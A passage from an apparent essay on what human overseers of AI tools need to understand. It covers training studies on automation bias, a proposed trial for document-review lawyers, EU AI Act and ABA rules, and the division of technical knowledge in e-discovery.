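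The pathologists' training slides also included some technical explanation. The assistant sometimes marked half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do. Cai and colleagues explained that it matches visual patterns and has no biological knowledge built in, so that one bizarre mistake would not make users distrust everything else. If the explanation works, technical understanding would reduce needless rejections, although most arguments for it are about catching errors.

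### Needless rejection, forgetting and new tools

A course can raise a combined score without making anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how, in an experiment that varied what people saw on the screen. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People made the appropriate choice, by accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice, in 61.8% of cases with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest, which added explanations and separate advice for each type of input.

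The improvement came entirely from accepting more advice. With the plain display, people overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the right advice. With the full display, they overrode 35% and 23%, so they were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, better than either group.

Much of the evidence on training lacks one of these two rates. The spacecraft experiments counted the wrong diagnoses students accepted, but not the right ones they rejected. The students may also have overridden the aid too often, although they had good means of avoiding that mistake. The Lahore trials scored the quality of diagnoses, which falls after either kind of mistake, so the scores don't show which one occurred. The debugging exercise by He and colleagues is the clearest case of training that made people reject more advice without making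 them better at telling which advice to reject. The lesson on GPT-3.5-turbo described earlier had a similar effect on questions about moral scenarios.

The evidence that training helps people catch errors is better for tool-specific training than for AI-literacy training, because Bahner and colleagues compared trained people with people who had only heard a warning. The effect of tool-specific training on needless rejection depends on what the training teaches. The AI-literacy trials with doctors and medical students had no untrained group, so they can't show whether the training helped or hurt.

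There is even less evidence on whether these effects last. The checking habits in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment lasted for the full two hours that they were measured. Kulesza's short tutorial on a music recommender still improved comprehension after five days, but comprehension is easier to keep than vigilance. The students' trust in the spacecraft's aid slowly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, and a lawyer who uses a good tool for six months will see far more correct answers than they did. Weekly summaries like those for the pathologists are a simple precaution, though nobody has compared pathologists who received them with those who did not.

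AI-literacy training should prepare doctors for a new tool better than training on a specific product does. A doctor who has learned to ask any language model for its evidence can do so with next year's model, whereas a list of one product's weaknesses may be out of date after an update. This advantage is still theoretical, because the Lahore trials each tested doctors with only one model.

Experience with one tool transfers badly to another, since students who had learned to distrust the spacecraft's alarm still trusted its diagnoses. One response is to redo the training for each new tool or version. Mozannar and colleagues' software produced its rules about traffic lights from the answers of only 25 people, who worked with and without the AI. A large firm could collect that many answers from its own reviewers whenever the vendor changes the model, as long as the vendor announces the change.

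### A trial that would separate the two kinds of understanding

None of these experiments taught one group how a tool behaves and another how it works, then compared how well the two groups caught its errors. The spacecraft students practised with failures, and the pathologists' slides covered both the tool's behaviour and its workings. The technical reading of the third premise, that an overseer must know the mechanism, therefore remains untested for the kind of work lawyers and doctors do.

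A suitable trial could use latent semantic indexing, which can be explained in a few sentences. Each lawyer would attend two one-hour lessons. The behavioural lesson would give the tool's error rates for several kinds of document, without explaining the errors, and let lawyers practise on those kinds of document with feedback. The technical lesson would explain that the tool ignores word order, gives each document one average position, and learns from the collection itself which words are related, but would not cover which documents the tool gets wrong.

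The experiment would randomly assign each lawyer to take both lessons, only the behavioural one, only the technical one, or neither. Lawyers not assigned a lesson would spend that hour on the legal issues in the case, so that all four groups had the same amount of teaching. A fifth group could take a two-hour general course on AI, so that the experiment could directly compare AI-literacy training with tool-specific training.

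A short written test, taken without the tool, would confirm that the lessons had taught different things, as Morris's test did in the simulated factory. The lawyers would then check the tool's labels on three sets of 100 documents, with ten wrong labels in each:

- The familiar set would contain the kinds of document that the behavioural lesson had covered.
- The deducible set would contain kinds that it had left out but whose errors follow from the mechanism, such as long agreements with a single relevant clause.
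- The last set would contain errors that neither lesson could predict, such as those from badly scanned pages.

The researchers would count separately how many wrong labels and how many right labels each lawyer rejected. Peh and colleagues recommend analysing such tasks with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their general readiness to object. They also recommend working out beforehand what the laziest strategy would score. Here, a lawyer who accepted every label would be right on 90% of the documents, so overall accuracy would be a nearly useless measure.

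Overseers have to decide where to look as well as check labels, so the trial should also give them 5,000 documents that the tool has set aside and time to open 200. Suppose 50 of the documents are relevant, and 40 of those are among 400 long agreements. A lawyer who opens 200 documents at random will find two relevant ones on average, while one who opens 200 of the long agreements will find about 20. Knowledge of the tool should make the largest difference in this task, and none of the training trials described here included anything like it.

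The most informative comparison is between lawyers who took both lessons and those who took only the behavioural one. If the technical lesson adds nothing even on the long agreements, a record of past errors is probably all that most overseers need, and the hour is better spent on practice. If it helps with those agreements but not with the familiar documents, how the tool works is worth teaching to people who will face new kinds of material. If lawyers who took neither lesson do as well as the rest, domain expertise is enough for this task without the training.

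Three months later, the same lawyers would return to use an updated version of the tool that makes different errors. This would test whether they remembered the lessons and whether the lessons still helped. It would also show which lawyers tested the new version before relying on it, which may be the most valuable habit a technical lesson could teach.

Such a trial would have to be larger than those in Lahore. Suppose the share of errors that each lawyer catches has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Researchers would then need about 63 lawyers per group, or 252 across the four main groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. With 22 per group, as in the trial of planted errors, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. A team with less money could compare just the group given both lessons with the group given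 only the behavioural one, using about 126 lawyers.

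## What law and professional rules require people to understand

Legislators and bar associations have written rules about what users of AI must know without waiting for such a trial. Some require users to know what a tool can do and where it fails, while others require only an effort to train people. The rules for lawyers described here do not require them to be able to explain an algorithm.

### The European duty to support AI literacy

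The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them professionally. A law firm that licenses a review tool is a deployer. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to both since 2 February 2025, regardless of the system's level of risk.

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, describes organisations' original duty under EU law as taking measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The new text adds that organisations don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. They must still consider what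 their staff already know, the context in which staff will use the system, and the people it will affect.

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The Omnibus did not change this definition. The definition leans towards behavioural understanding, but it is so general that a lawyer could satisfy it without knowing anything about the errors made by the tool she supervises.

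The preamble to the Omnibus gives the burden on organisations, especially small ones, as the reason for the weaker duty. It cites no evidence that training fails or that users need to know less, and it still calls AI literacy a strategic priority.

The Commission's questions and answers predate the change. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, the Commission expected a literacy programme to provide a general understanding of AI and to consider the risks of the organisation's particular systems. Organisations could keep internal records instead of issuing certificates. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, repeats the Commission's warning that asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient". A firm that only circulates a manual has a somewhat better defence under the new wording, because it no longer has to ensure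 any result. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* explains that national market surveillance authorities enforce the article.

### Overseers of high-risk systems

The Act's more specific rules on oversight, Articles 14 and 26, cover only high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed both articles without changing their wording, so as of December 2026 neither is binding yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

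Most document review will probably fall outside the rules for high-risk AI. Annex III covers AI that helps judicial authorities research facts and law, but not a private firm's search through its client's email. A tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms is much more likely to count as high-risk.

Article 14 is a duty on the provider. In the text that the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

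- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Most of the knowledge on this list is about how the system behaves. An overseer can detect an anomaly without knowing its technical cause, as when a radiologist notices that a tool's alerts have doubled since the hospital bought a new scanner. Someone has to find the cause, but Article 14 does not require that person to be the overseer.

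*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not achieve much, since most students in the spacecraft experiment were still unprepared after receiving only a warning. A provider could comply by displaying a prominent on-screen notice and leave overseers almost as likely to accept wrong output as before.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply where the law exempts certain uses, such as policing, on the grounds that it would be disproportionate. Because the rule relies on repeating the check, it protects people even when the overseers know little about the system's errors.

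The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article lists competence and training separately, so a deployer who can prove only that an overseer attended a course has met only one part of the requirement.

The article doesn't define "necessary". *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covered only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 as well. Until they appear, a deployer could reasonably start from the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to include the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and an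 overseer who doesn't know those facts can hardly be competent to monitor the system.

For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit the duties in Article 14 where product law already gives equivalent protection. This power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital would still have to choose competent overseers even if the Commission relaxed the design requirements for a medical device.

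### The American lawyer's duty of competence

Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct requires lawyers to represent their clients competently. Since 2012, comment 8 to the rule has advised them to keep up with changes in the law and its practice, "including the benefits and risks associated with ...". The Model Rules bind lawyers only where a state adopts them, but most states have adopted this comment in some form.

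Knowing a tool's benefits and risks is mainly behavioural understanding. The comment also limits the duty to "relevant" technology, so a lawyer who never handles large document collections doesn't have to study review software. The expectation is higher for litigators. Delgado and colleagues describe familiarity with technology-assisted review as part of their core professional competence. Litigators should know enough to advise a client on whether and how to use it, and to defend that choice to the opposing party and the judge.

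In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied the duty to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they use, so a general course on language models would not be enough. They do not need to become experts in the technology, but the committee expects them to keep their knowledge up to date as the tools change.

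Lawyers can acquire this understanding themselves or get advice from people with expertise in the tool. For example, a partner may ask the firm's review specialist how well a tool handles scanned letters. But the partner remains responsible for the work, and the advice can't replace verification of the tool's output or the partner's professional judgement about the case. The opinion warns that relying on the output without appropriate verification could breach the duty of competence.

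How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The committee gives the example of a lawyer who wants AI to summarize many long contracts. If she has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, she may not have to read all the others.

This is a sensible rule, but the opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be. Suppose the lawyer checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean almost 60 wrong summaries in the next thousand. If the errors could do serious harm, she needs to check more. She needs some statistics to decide how many, but she doesn't need to know how the model produces a summary.

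The opinion's confidentiality rules do require lawyers to know whether a tool learns from what users enter. A tool that does might later reveal one client's information to someone else. Lawyers must obtain the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into such a tool, and standard wording in an engagement letter isn't enough. They should read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy or consult someone who has. Behavioural understanding would not protect clients, because a lawyer could use a tool for years without discovering from its output that it keeps client data.

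Supervising lawyers must also make sure their staff are trained in the tools they use. The committee suggests that this training cover the basics of the technology and the tools' capabilities and limitations, but it does not require any particular technical content.

### Judge Peck's test

In a 2011 article, Andrew Peck wrote that he might be less interested in the science behind the "black box" than in high recall and precision. But he would still want to know what the lawyers had done and why that produced defensible results. He expected proof of a valid process, including quality control, and suggested that the opposing party might need to see the documents used to train the software.

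Peck applied this approach the next year in *Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, when he became the first judge to approve predictive coding, another name for review with a trained classifier. The plaintiffs argued that the method first had to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which sets standards for expert testimony. Peck replied that the rule governs evidence at trial, not how lawyers search for documents. *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice* (Endo, 2018) cites an article by David Waxse and Brenda Yoakum-Kriz that argues the opposite. Even if Rule 702 did apply, the lawyers could call an expert to explain the software and would not need to understand it as well as the expert does.

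Peck later observed in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) that the initial training set matters much less in continuous active learning. The opposing party could instead rely on an estimate of recall, samples of the rejected documents, and any visible gaps in what it received.

To pass Peck's test, a lawyer must be able to design a fair sample, interpret the result and describe the process. The same skills apply to keywords, classifiers and language models, so courts don't need a new rule for each technology. A lawyer can also pass without explaining things nobody can explain, such as the LSI errors that puzzled Dumais.

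### Reasons that an opponent can contest

Endo objects that accurate results may not be enough to make a procedure fair. Under American due process, people's participation in decisions about their rights matters, partly because it makes the outcome legitimate. Predictive coding generally does not provide reasons for its decisions, especially reasons tied to the legal issues. A litigant may therefore receive a fairly complete set of documents but be unable to understand or challenge how the other side chose them.

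Endo gives the example of an employee who sues a multinational company for discrimination. Three supervisors who each send or receive a hundred emails a day accumulate more than 100,000 in a year. Endo accepts that software may make such a claim affordable. But to question the company's search, the employee must hire a computer expert, possibly for more than the claim is worth, or else trust the results without knowing how the software produced them. Courts developed their approach mainly in disputes between parties who could afford experts, such as Rio Tinto and Vale, which were each worth more than $25 billion.

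Endo wants courts to adapt the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Under that test, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Endo would explicitly add the effect on participation, so a court could require more explanation even when the search seems accurate.

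A company might reply that human review was no easier to contest. Opponents rarely learned why a junior lawyer had rejected a particular email, and Blair and Maron's experiment shows that a search directed by skilled people can miss many relevant documents. This weakens the argument for holding software to a higher standard. However, a judge who suspected a problem could ask the junior lawyer why, and the lawyer could answer in terms of the case.

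An explanation of the algorithm would not help the employee much. Suppose the company's reviewers marked complaints about a supervisor's "tone" as irrelevant, and the classifier learned to rank similar messages last. The employee's lawyer could dispute the reviewers' judgement without knowing what a word weight is, and the formula for logistic regression would not help her do it. She would need to see the reviewers' criteria and some of the examples they rejected.

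The company's lawyer needs some technical understanding to give a useful account. He has to know, for example, that the reviewers' labels determine the ranking, and whether a keyword filter removed documents before the classifier processed them. He would need to know this even if it turns out that an overseer can find new mistakes using only a record of past ones.

Generative tools partly address Endo's complaint because they can explain each label in ordinary language. But the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the label, and it helps an opponent only if the court lets the opponent see it. The plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case did not even get the error estimates they asked for. Peck's test is a good standard for the lawyer who runs the search, but it offers little to an opponent who gets neither the explanations nor the error estimates.

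### A military rule that refers to the technology

The US Department of Defense goes further in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Training must ensure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic operational conditions. Relevant personnel must also have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its developers built it.

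"Functioning" could mean what a system does or how it works inside, but the requirement about technology and development clearly includes some technical understanding. The requirement does not demand that understanding of every operator, since "relevant personnel" could be engineers or testers. The stricter rule makes sense for weapons because an enemy will try to create conditions the tests did not cover.

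### How to show compliance

The table classifies each rule by the understanding it requires and lists evidence that could show compliance. The last two columns are interpretations because regulators and courts have settled few of these points.

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence of compliance | Is a training certificate enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | A process: measures to support literacy | Records of training suited to staff and their work | Probably, if the course suits the work |
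| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that makes behavioural understanding possible | Tests in which typical users monitor and override the system | No, the duty concerns the product |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, in practice mainly behavioural | Results on realistic cases, plus proof of authority and support | No, it shows only training |
| Model Rule 1.1, comment 8 | Behavioural: benefits and risks | Sound choices about technology in actual cases | No |
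| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Behavioural, plus how the tool handles client data | Notes of tests, expert advice and checks on output | No |
| Judge Peck's test | A valid process and good results | Recall and precision estimates, with the sampling method | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Behavioural and some technical | Exercises in realistic conditions | No, unless it records such exercises |

A certificate is most likely to mislead under Article 4. Suppose a firm gives 200 lawyers a two-hour course on AI, adapted to legal work, and records who attended. The firm has probably complied, because it took a measure to support their AI literacy, even if half of them could not name one kind of document that their review tool handles badly. A client would learn very little from the attendance record about whether the lawyers can supervise the tool.

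American lawyers can satisfy continuing-education rules without meeting their separate duty of competence. Since 2017, Florida has required its lawyers to take three hours of technology courses every three years. A lawyer can meet this requirement with a course on password security and then supervise a document review the following week.

A hospital preparing for Article 26 could test each radiologist on 100 past scans with the tool's output, including some known errors, and record how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject. No rule in the table explicitly requires such a test, but it would be much stronger evidence than a certificate. The file should also show that the radiologist may suspend the tool and has enough time to examine the scans.

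## Who in an organisation holds the technical knowledge

The ABA's ethics committee lets a lawyer take advice from someone who knows the tool better. Many firms already work this way, with support staff, consultants and vendors assisting the lawyer who signs off on the work. Together they may know far more about a tool than any one of them does. But their knowledge protects the client only if it reaches whoever makes the decisions. Two studies of lawyers and technical specialists in document review suggest that this happens in some cases but not in others.

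### What lawyers left to others

People whose work depends on an algorithm often invent theories about how it behaves. Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Who needs imagination?*, looked for such theories among users of review software and found little interest in the subject. They conducted 20 interviews with American legal professionals who designed, bought or used these tools, and watched 15 hours of training videos. One senior partner summed up the general attitude as "oh, it's AI. It's magic." Many interviewees were reluctant to discuss the software in depth and suggested talking to someone else at their firm, although they or their colleagues had described them as leaders in using it.

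The training videos did little to change this. About three-quarters of Relativity's main video taught users to navigate the interface, rather than explaining how the software worked or warning about its limitations. The lack of warnings is probably the more serious problem. A lawyer could finish the video knowing how to operate the software but without a technical or behavioural understanding of it.

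Craig Ball, who writes training materials on review software, tells lawyers about a colleague who said she didn't need to know how planes stay aloft to fly on one. Ball replies that this is true only for passengers. The lawyer who signs for a document production is more than a passenger, but a firm can employ someone else to understand and run the software.

Mulligan and Kluttz (2019), in *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, describe a broader study based on interviews with companies that sell review software and legal professionals who decide whether to use it. They argue against treating lawyers as "relatively passive recipients of system wisdom" who can challenge a tool only through legal procedures outside it. Lurie and Mulligan refer readers to that project for their detailed methods, so the two papers probably share interviews and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

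Twenty people can't represent the American legal profession, and some of them were consultants who make a living from knowledge that lawyers lack. One said his firm had "nearly never" seen a statistical measure in a review agreement that could withstand basic scrutiny. He may be right, but he had a service to sell. The paper appeared in 2021, before generative review tools came into regular use, and lawyers may have become more curious since. It also didn't test whether the more curious lawyers caught more errors.

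### Why they asked so little

Only one of Lurie and Mulligan's three explanations concerns who holds the technical knowledge. New specialists have taken over part of the work, and lawyers now tend to see their own job as supplying the software's inputs and reviewing its outputs. They treat everything in between as technical, but some of it requires legal judgement. Deciding when to stop a review, for instance, determines how many relevant documents the other side will never see, even though it sounds like a technical matter. The lawyers relied heavily on what vendors told them and to some degree on evaluations by technical staff, though it was unclear how the staff carried these out.

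The market also discourages questions about the software, because nobody gains much by looking for its weaknesses. Clients want cheaper reviews, and many now deal directly with the vendor and tell their law firm which platform to use. Firms buy the tools partly to advertise that they have them. An interviewee at one service provider wanted clients to define everyone's roles more clearly, but wouldn't tell a law firm to go away, because law firms were customers too.

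The last explanation is that the rules protect lawyers from the most visible kind of error, handing over a privileged document. Under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can arrange to take such a document back without losing the privilege. The interviewees were keen to discuss these accidents but generally unconcerned about relevant documents that the software had wrongly set aside. Their routine checks covered almost nothing except documents marked for production.

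A lawyer with a degree in machine learning would face the same incentives. The party that misses a document rarely suffers for it, and may benefit if the document is damaging to its case. If these explanations are right, teaching lawyers how the software works would not be enough to get them to check the documents it set aside.

Lurie and Mulligan also suggest that lawyers may feel they already understand the tool, because they choose its training examples and can look at every prediction. This would be another case of the illusion of explanatory depth, though the interviews can't confirm it.

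### How lawyers and computer scientists taught each other

Some lawyers had behaved very differently a decade earlier, in the TREC Legal Track. The track grew out of a lawsuit against tobacco companies, in which 25 government archivists and lawyers spent six months reviewing about 200,000 White House emails that keywords had flagged. They had no time even to sample the other 19.8 million records. Jason Baron, the director of litigation at the US National Archives, then asked the computer scientists who ran the TREC conference to help test better methods. Delgado and colleagues consider it unusual that a lawyer approached computer scientists, because computer scientists more often look for a field where they can apply their techniques.

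For the Track, lawyers wrote fictional complaints and requests for documents. One request was for all documents about placing tobacco products in films and television shows. Teams then searched about seven million documents from real tobacco litigation and, in later years, a collection of Enron emails.

From 2008, a litigator served as Topic Authority for each request and played the senior lawyer, while the team played the hired vendor. The Topic Authorities explained the requests, settled disputed labels and commented on how the teams had worked, so they were in effect training the technologists as well as the software.

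The computer scientists learned that they couldn't treat a legal request as an ordinary search query. Its meaning depended on the complaint behind it, and a lawyer's idea of relevance could change as the case developed. In 2009 the Topic Authorities criticised some teams for defining relevance as they went along and for not knowing what to ask. They advised teams to explore the collection early and to bring specific questions with example documents. They also complained that some teams cared more about testing a favourite technique than about finding what the lawyer needed. Teams said meetings with the litigators had corrected their first reading of the requests.

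The lawyers learned to express their aims as measurements, with recall standing for completeness and precision for the cost of reading irrelevant documents. The Track also combined the two in a single score, the F measure, which in its simplest form is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A search with 75% recall and 60% precision has an F1 score of 67%, the same as a search with 60% recall and 75% precision. If 200 documents are relevant, the first search misses 50 and the second misses 80. A computer scientist can calculate the score, but choosing between the searches requires knowing what matters most in the case. The Track's organisers decided that recall should take priority in litigation.

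The lawyers' goal of finding every relevant document also changed how the researchers measured recall. Other TREC exercises judged only documents that at least one team had found, assuming that the teams together would find nearly everything. This was a poor assumption for the lawyers' goal because all the teams might miss the same documents, so the organisers also sampled documents that every team had rejected.

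The litigators also found mistakes in their own profession's work. Law students and professional reviewers had labelled the sample documents, and when the Topic Authorities ruled on disputed labels in 2009, they found "flagrant errors" and warned that human review might be more flawed than lawyers realised. ABA Journal's *Still Searching* mentions a later study that attributed about 90% of missed documents to clear human error. Such mistakes are easy to overlook when each profession trusts the other's part of the work. The computer scientist assumes the labels are correct because lawyers supplied them, while the senior lawyer sees only the software's results. The Track exposed the labelling errors because someone with authority to define relevance went back to the labels.

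All this took six years and a lot of work by many organisations. Delgado and colleagues think it helped that litigators and computer scientists had similar professional prestige, so each could criticise the other. A paralegal who doubts a vendor's chief scientist is in a weaker position. The legal profession also had existing rules on what a proper document search involves, which gave the teams a standard to meet.

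The evidence for this success comes from 102 documents and interviews with seven of the Track's coordinators, who had reason to view it favourably. Nobody tested what the lawyers had learned. The Track also reached only a small group. One of its Topic Authorities was Maura Grossman, who later developed continuous active learning with Gordon Cormack. Perhaps the Track mainly produced specialists for other lawyers to consult, which would explain why Lurie and Mulligan later found so little curiosity among lawyers generally.

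### Weaknesses a lawyer can ask about

How closely lawyers need to supervise the technical work depends partly on what can go wrong with it. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes six weaknesses that could arise by accident or that a dishonest party could exploit. The table gives an example of each and a request that could help expose or prevent it.

| Weakness | Example | What a lawyer could ask for |
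|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative training examples | The examples include nothing from one mailing list, so the software ignores the list | Some examples chosen at random |
| Misleading documents | Poor text recognition fills documents with spelling mistakes | Details of how the vendor prepared the text |
| Several requests in one model | 100,000 documents about patents drown out 21 about a technical standards group | Recall for each request |
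| Stopping too early | The review ends before the software reaches an unusual group of documents | A sample of unread documents from each group |
| Overall measurements | Good results on reports hide poor results on emails | Recall for each type of document |
| Private test collections | A company often in court knows which settings miss short messages | Reasons for the chosen settings |

Understanding the weakness in overall measurements takes only arithmetic. Suppose 800 reports and 200 emails are relevant, and the software finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Its overall recall is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%, which many lawyers would accept. But its recall is 87.5% on the reports and only 25% on the emails, where people are more likely to have written something candid.

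Epic made a similar complaint in its antitrust case against Apple. It said that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple produced were versions of one automatically generated email. Epic warned that overall recall could exceed 75% even if recall on everything else was just 57%. Epic's calculation is correct. If the remaining 1.6 million documents were 57% of the other documents Apple should have produced, about 1.2 million would be missing, but overall recall would still be 76%.

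Guha and colleagues also ran a small simulation of stopping too early. They gave a classifier one relevant document as an example and hid another among 1,329 irrelevant emails. The classifier then received one label at a time. It marked the hidden document irrelevant with high confidence until about the 400th label, so a reviewer who stopped before then would have missed it. The researchers used a very simple model and say other software may behave differently.

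Nobody knows how often these problems occur in real cases. Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but less dangerous than many people fear, because courts can punish deliberate manipulation and opponents may uncover missing documents by questioning witnesses. In a simulation by Cormack and Grossman, continuous active learning also reached high recall on each part of a multi-part request. Guha and colleagues want tests on more kinds of data before they dismiss the problem.

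The article argues that lawyers can supervise the technology without handing control to engineers, provided they have "the right technical knowledge and assistance". A lawyer can ask for recall on emails without knowing any machine learning, but would probably need help to design a sample with enough relevant emails for a reliable answer. The article also recommends checking whether a vendor's algorithm is robust across groups of documents, which few lawyers could judge. Two of its three authors were studying for a law degree and a computer science doctorate at the same time, and most firms can't hire people with that combination of training.

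The article also suggests giving an independent expert access to the software and the data under a confidentiality agreement. That expert could advise the judge on whether the search was reasonable, which would help an opponent who can't afford a specialist.

### The case for relying on specialists, and the case against

A specialist who runs thirty reviews a year sees more of a tool's failures than a litigator who runs two, and is more likely to notice when an update changes how the tool behaves. The work also draws on statistics and information retrieval, which take years to learn. If every litigator had to master them, clients would pay for a lot of training their lawyers seldom used.

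Firms seem to be moving in this direction. *Augmented Lawyering* (2021) found that new AI-related jobs were concentrated in teams that mix lawyers with people from other disciplines. Traditional law firms found it harder to recruit, coordinate and motivate such teams, and to redraw the boundaries between professions, than to pay for the technology. Grossman told ABA Journal that small teams of lawyers now need to understand the subtleties of predictive coding and sampling. A team can meet that standard by relying on one or two members who have the knowledge, as long as the rest listen to them.

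The strongest reason for caution is that the lawyer may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Lawyers remain responsible for the work of outside discovery providers, as EDRM's *Ethical Considerations* points out, but a lawyer who can't judge that work has to trust the provider's reputation. The provider may also be the company that sold the software. Hiring a second specialist to check the first helps, but if they disagree, someone still has to decide between them. David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach, whom Guha and colleagues cite, expect disputes over document searches to turn into battles between rival technologists.

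The specialist may also know less about the mechanism than the lawyer assumes. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on AI in the professions, contrasts older expert systems, whose rules people wrote and could read, with models that derive their rules from data. With some of these models, even experts can only infer the rules by comparing inputs with outputs. A vendor's engineer can explain how the software learns but may not know why it rejected a particular email.

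The chapter recommends building tools whose predictions professionals can challenge. It argues that people understand a model better by asking why it chose one answer instead of another, and that they would learn almost nothing from a list of all 500 features behind a prediction. Lawyers can likewise ask a specialist why one complaint ranked below another, which is easier to answer usefully than how the ranking works.

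Dividing the knowledge can also leave a gap that neither person notices. A specialist who runs latent semantic indexing knows to repeat the tests when new kinds of documents arrive, but the lawyer is the one who hears that the client has found 200,000 engineering files. If the lawyer doesn't think to tell the specialist, nobody repeats the tests.

Some decisions leave no time to consult anyone. A lawyer can wait a day for a specialist to explain an odd recall figure, but a radiologist with a queue of scans can't call an engineer about each one. A hospital can leave testing and monitoring to specialists, but radiologists themselves need to know the tool's main error patterns before they read a scan.

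### The least that the expert must keep

No study has tested how little an expert can know and still oversee the tool when a specialist handles the mechanism. The Legal Track, the interviews and the weaknesses in discovery software together suggest that the expert needs to know at least four things, but this is an inference, not a finding of any of those studies.

Suppose customers sue a carmaker for ignoring brake failures, and the carmaker's lawyer has a specialist run the document review. The lawyer must still decide whether a mechanic's note about a "soft pedal" counts as a report of brake failure, and whether raising recall from 75% to 85% is worth reading 20,000 more documents. The specialist can estimate the cost of each choice but can't say what the lawsuit requires. The lawyer should also label some borderline examples personally, because a classifier will learn whatever definition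 the reviewers apply.

The lawyer must also ask for both overall recall and recall on the engineers' chat messages, because those messages may contain the earliest warnings. The lawyer should ask how uncertain each figure is, who judged the sample, and whether the sample included documents that a keyword filter removed before the software ran.

**Recognising an inadequate answer** is probably the hardest part for the lawyer to keep without some technical understanding. If the specialist reports 90% recall, the lawyer has to know to ask whether that figure counts the relevant documents that the keyword filter removed. A report of 80% recall on chat messages is weak evidence if the sample contained only five relevant messages and the software found four, because the 95% confidence interval then runs from about 28% to more than 99%. An assurance that the algorithm is the best on the market doesn't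 answer a question about recall.

To spot these faults, the lawyer needs to know the stages of the search and a little about sampling, but not how the software calculates a score. A firm could test its lawyers on this by giving them a few specialists' reports with planted mistakes.

The lawyer still can't ask about a problem they have never heard of, such as the effect of combining several requests in one model. One remedy is to ask every specialist what could make the results wrong or out of date, which requires no technical training. For latent semantic indexing, a good answer would mention new documents. The lawyer may not notice if an answer leaves something out, so a second specialist is worth paying for when the stakes are high.

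Finally, the lawyer needs **the authority to stop**. If the carmaker chose the platform and hired the vendor itself, its lawyer may have to persuade both of them before delaying a production. It is better to agree before the review begins on who can delay a production and who pays for another round of searching. Otherwise, a lawyer who doubts the figures a week before the deadline will have a strong reason to accept them.
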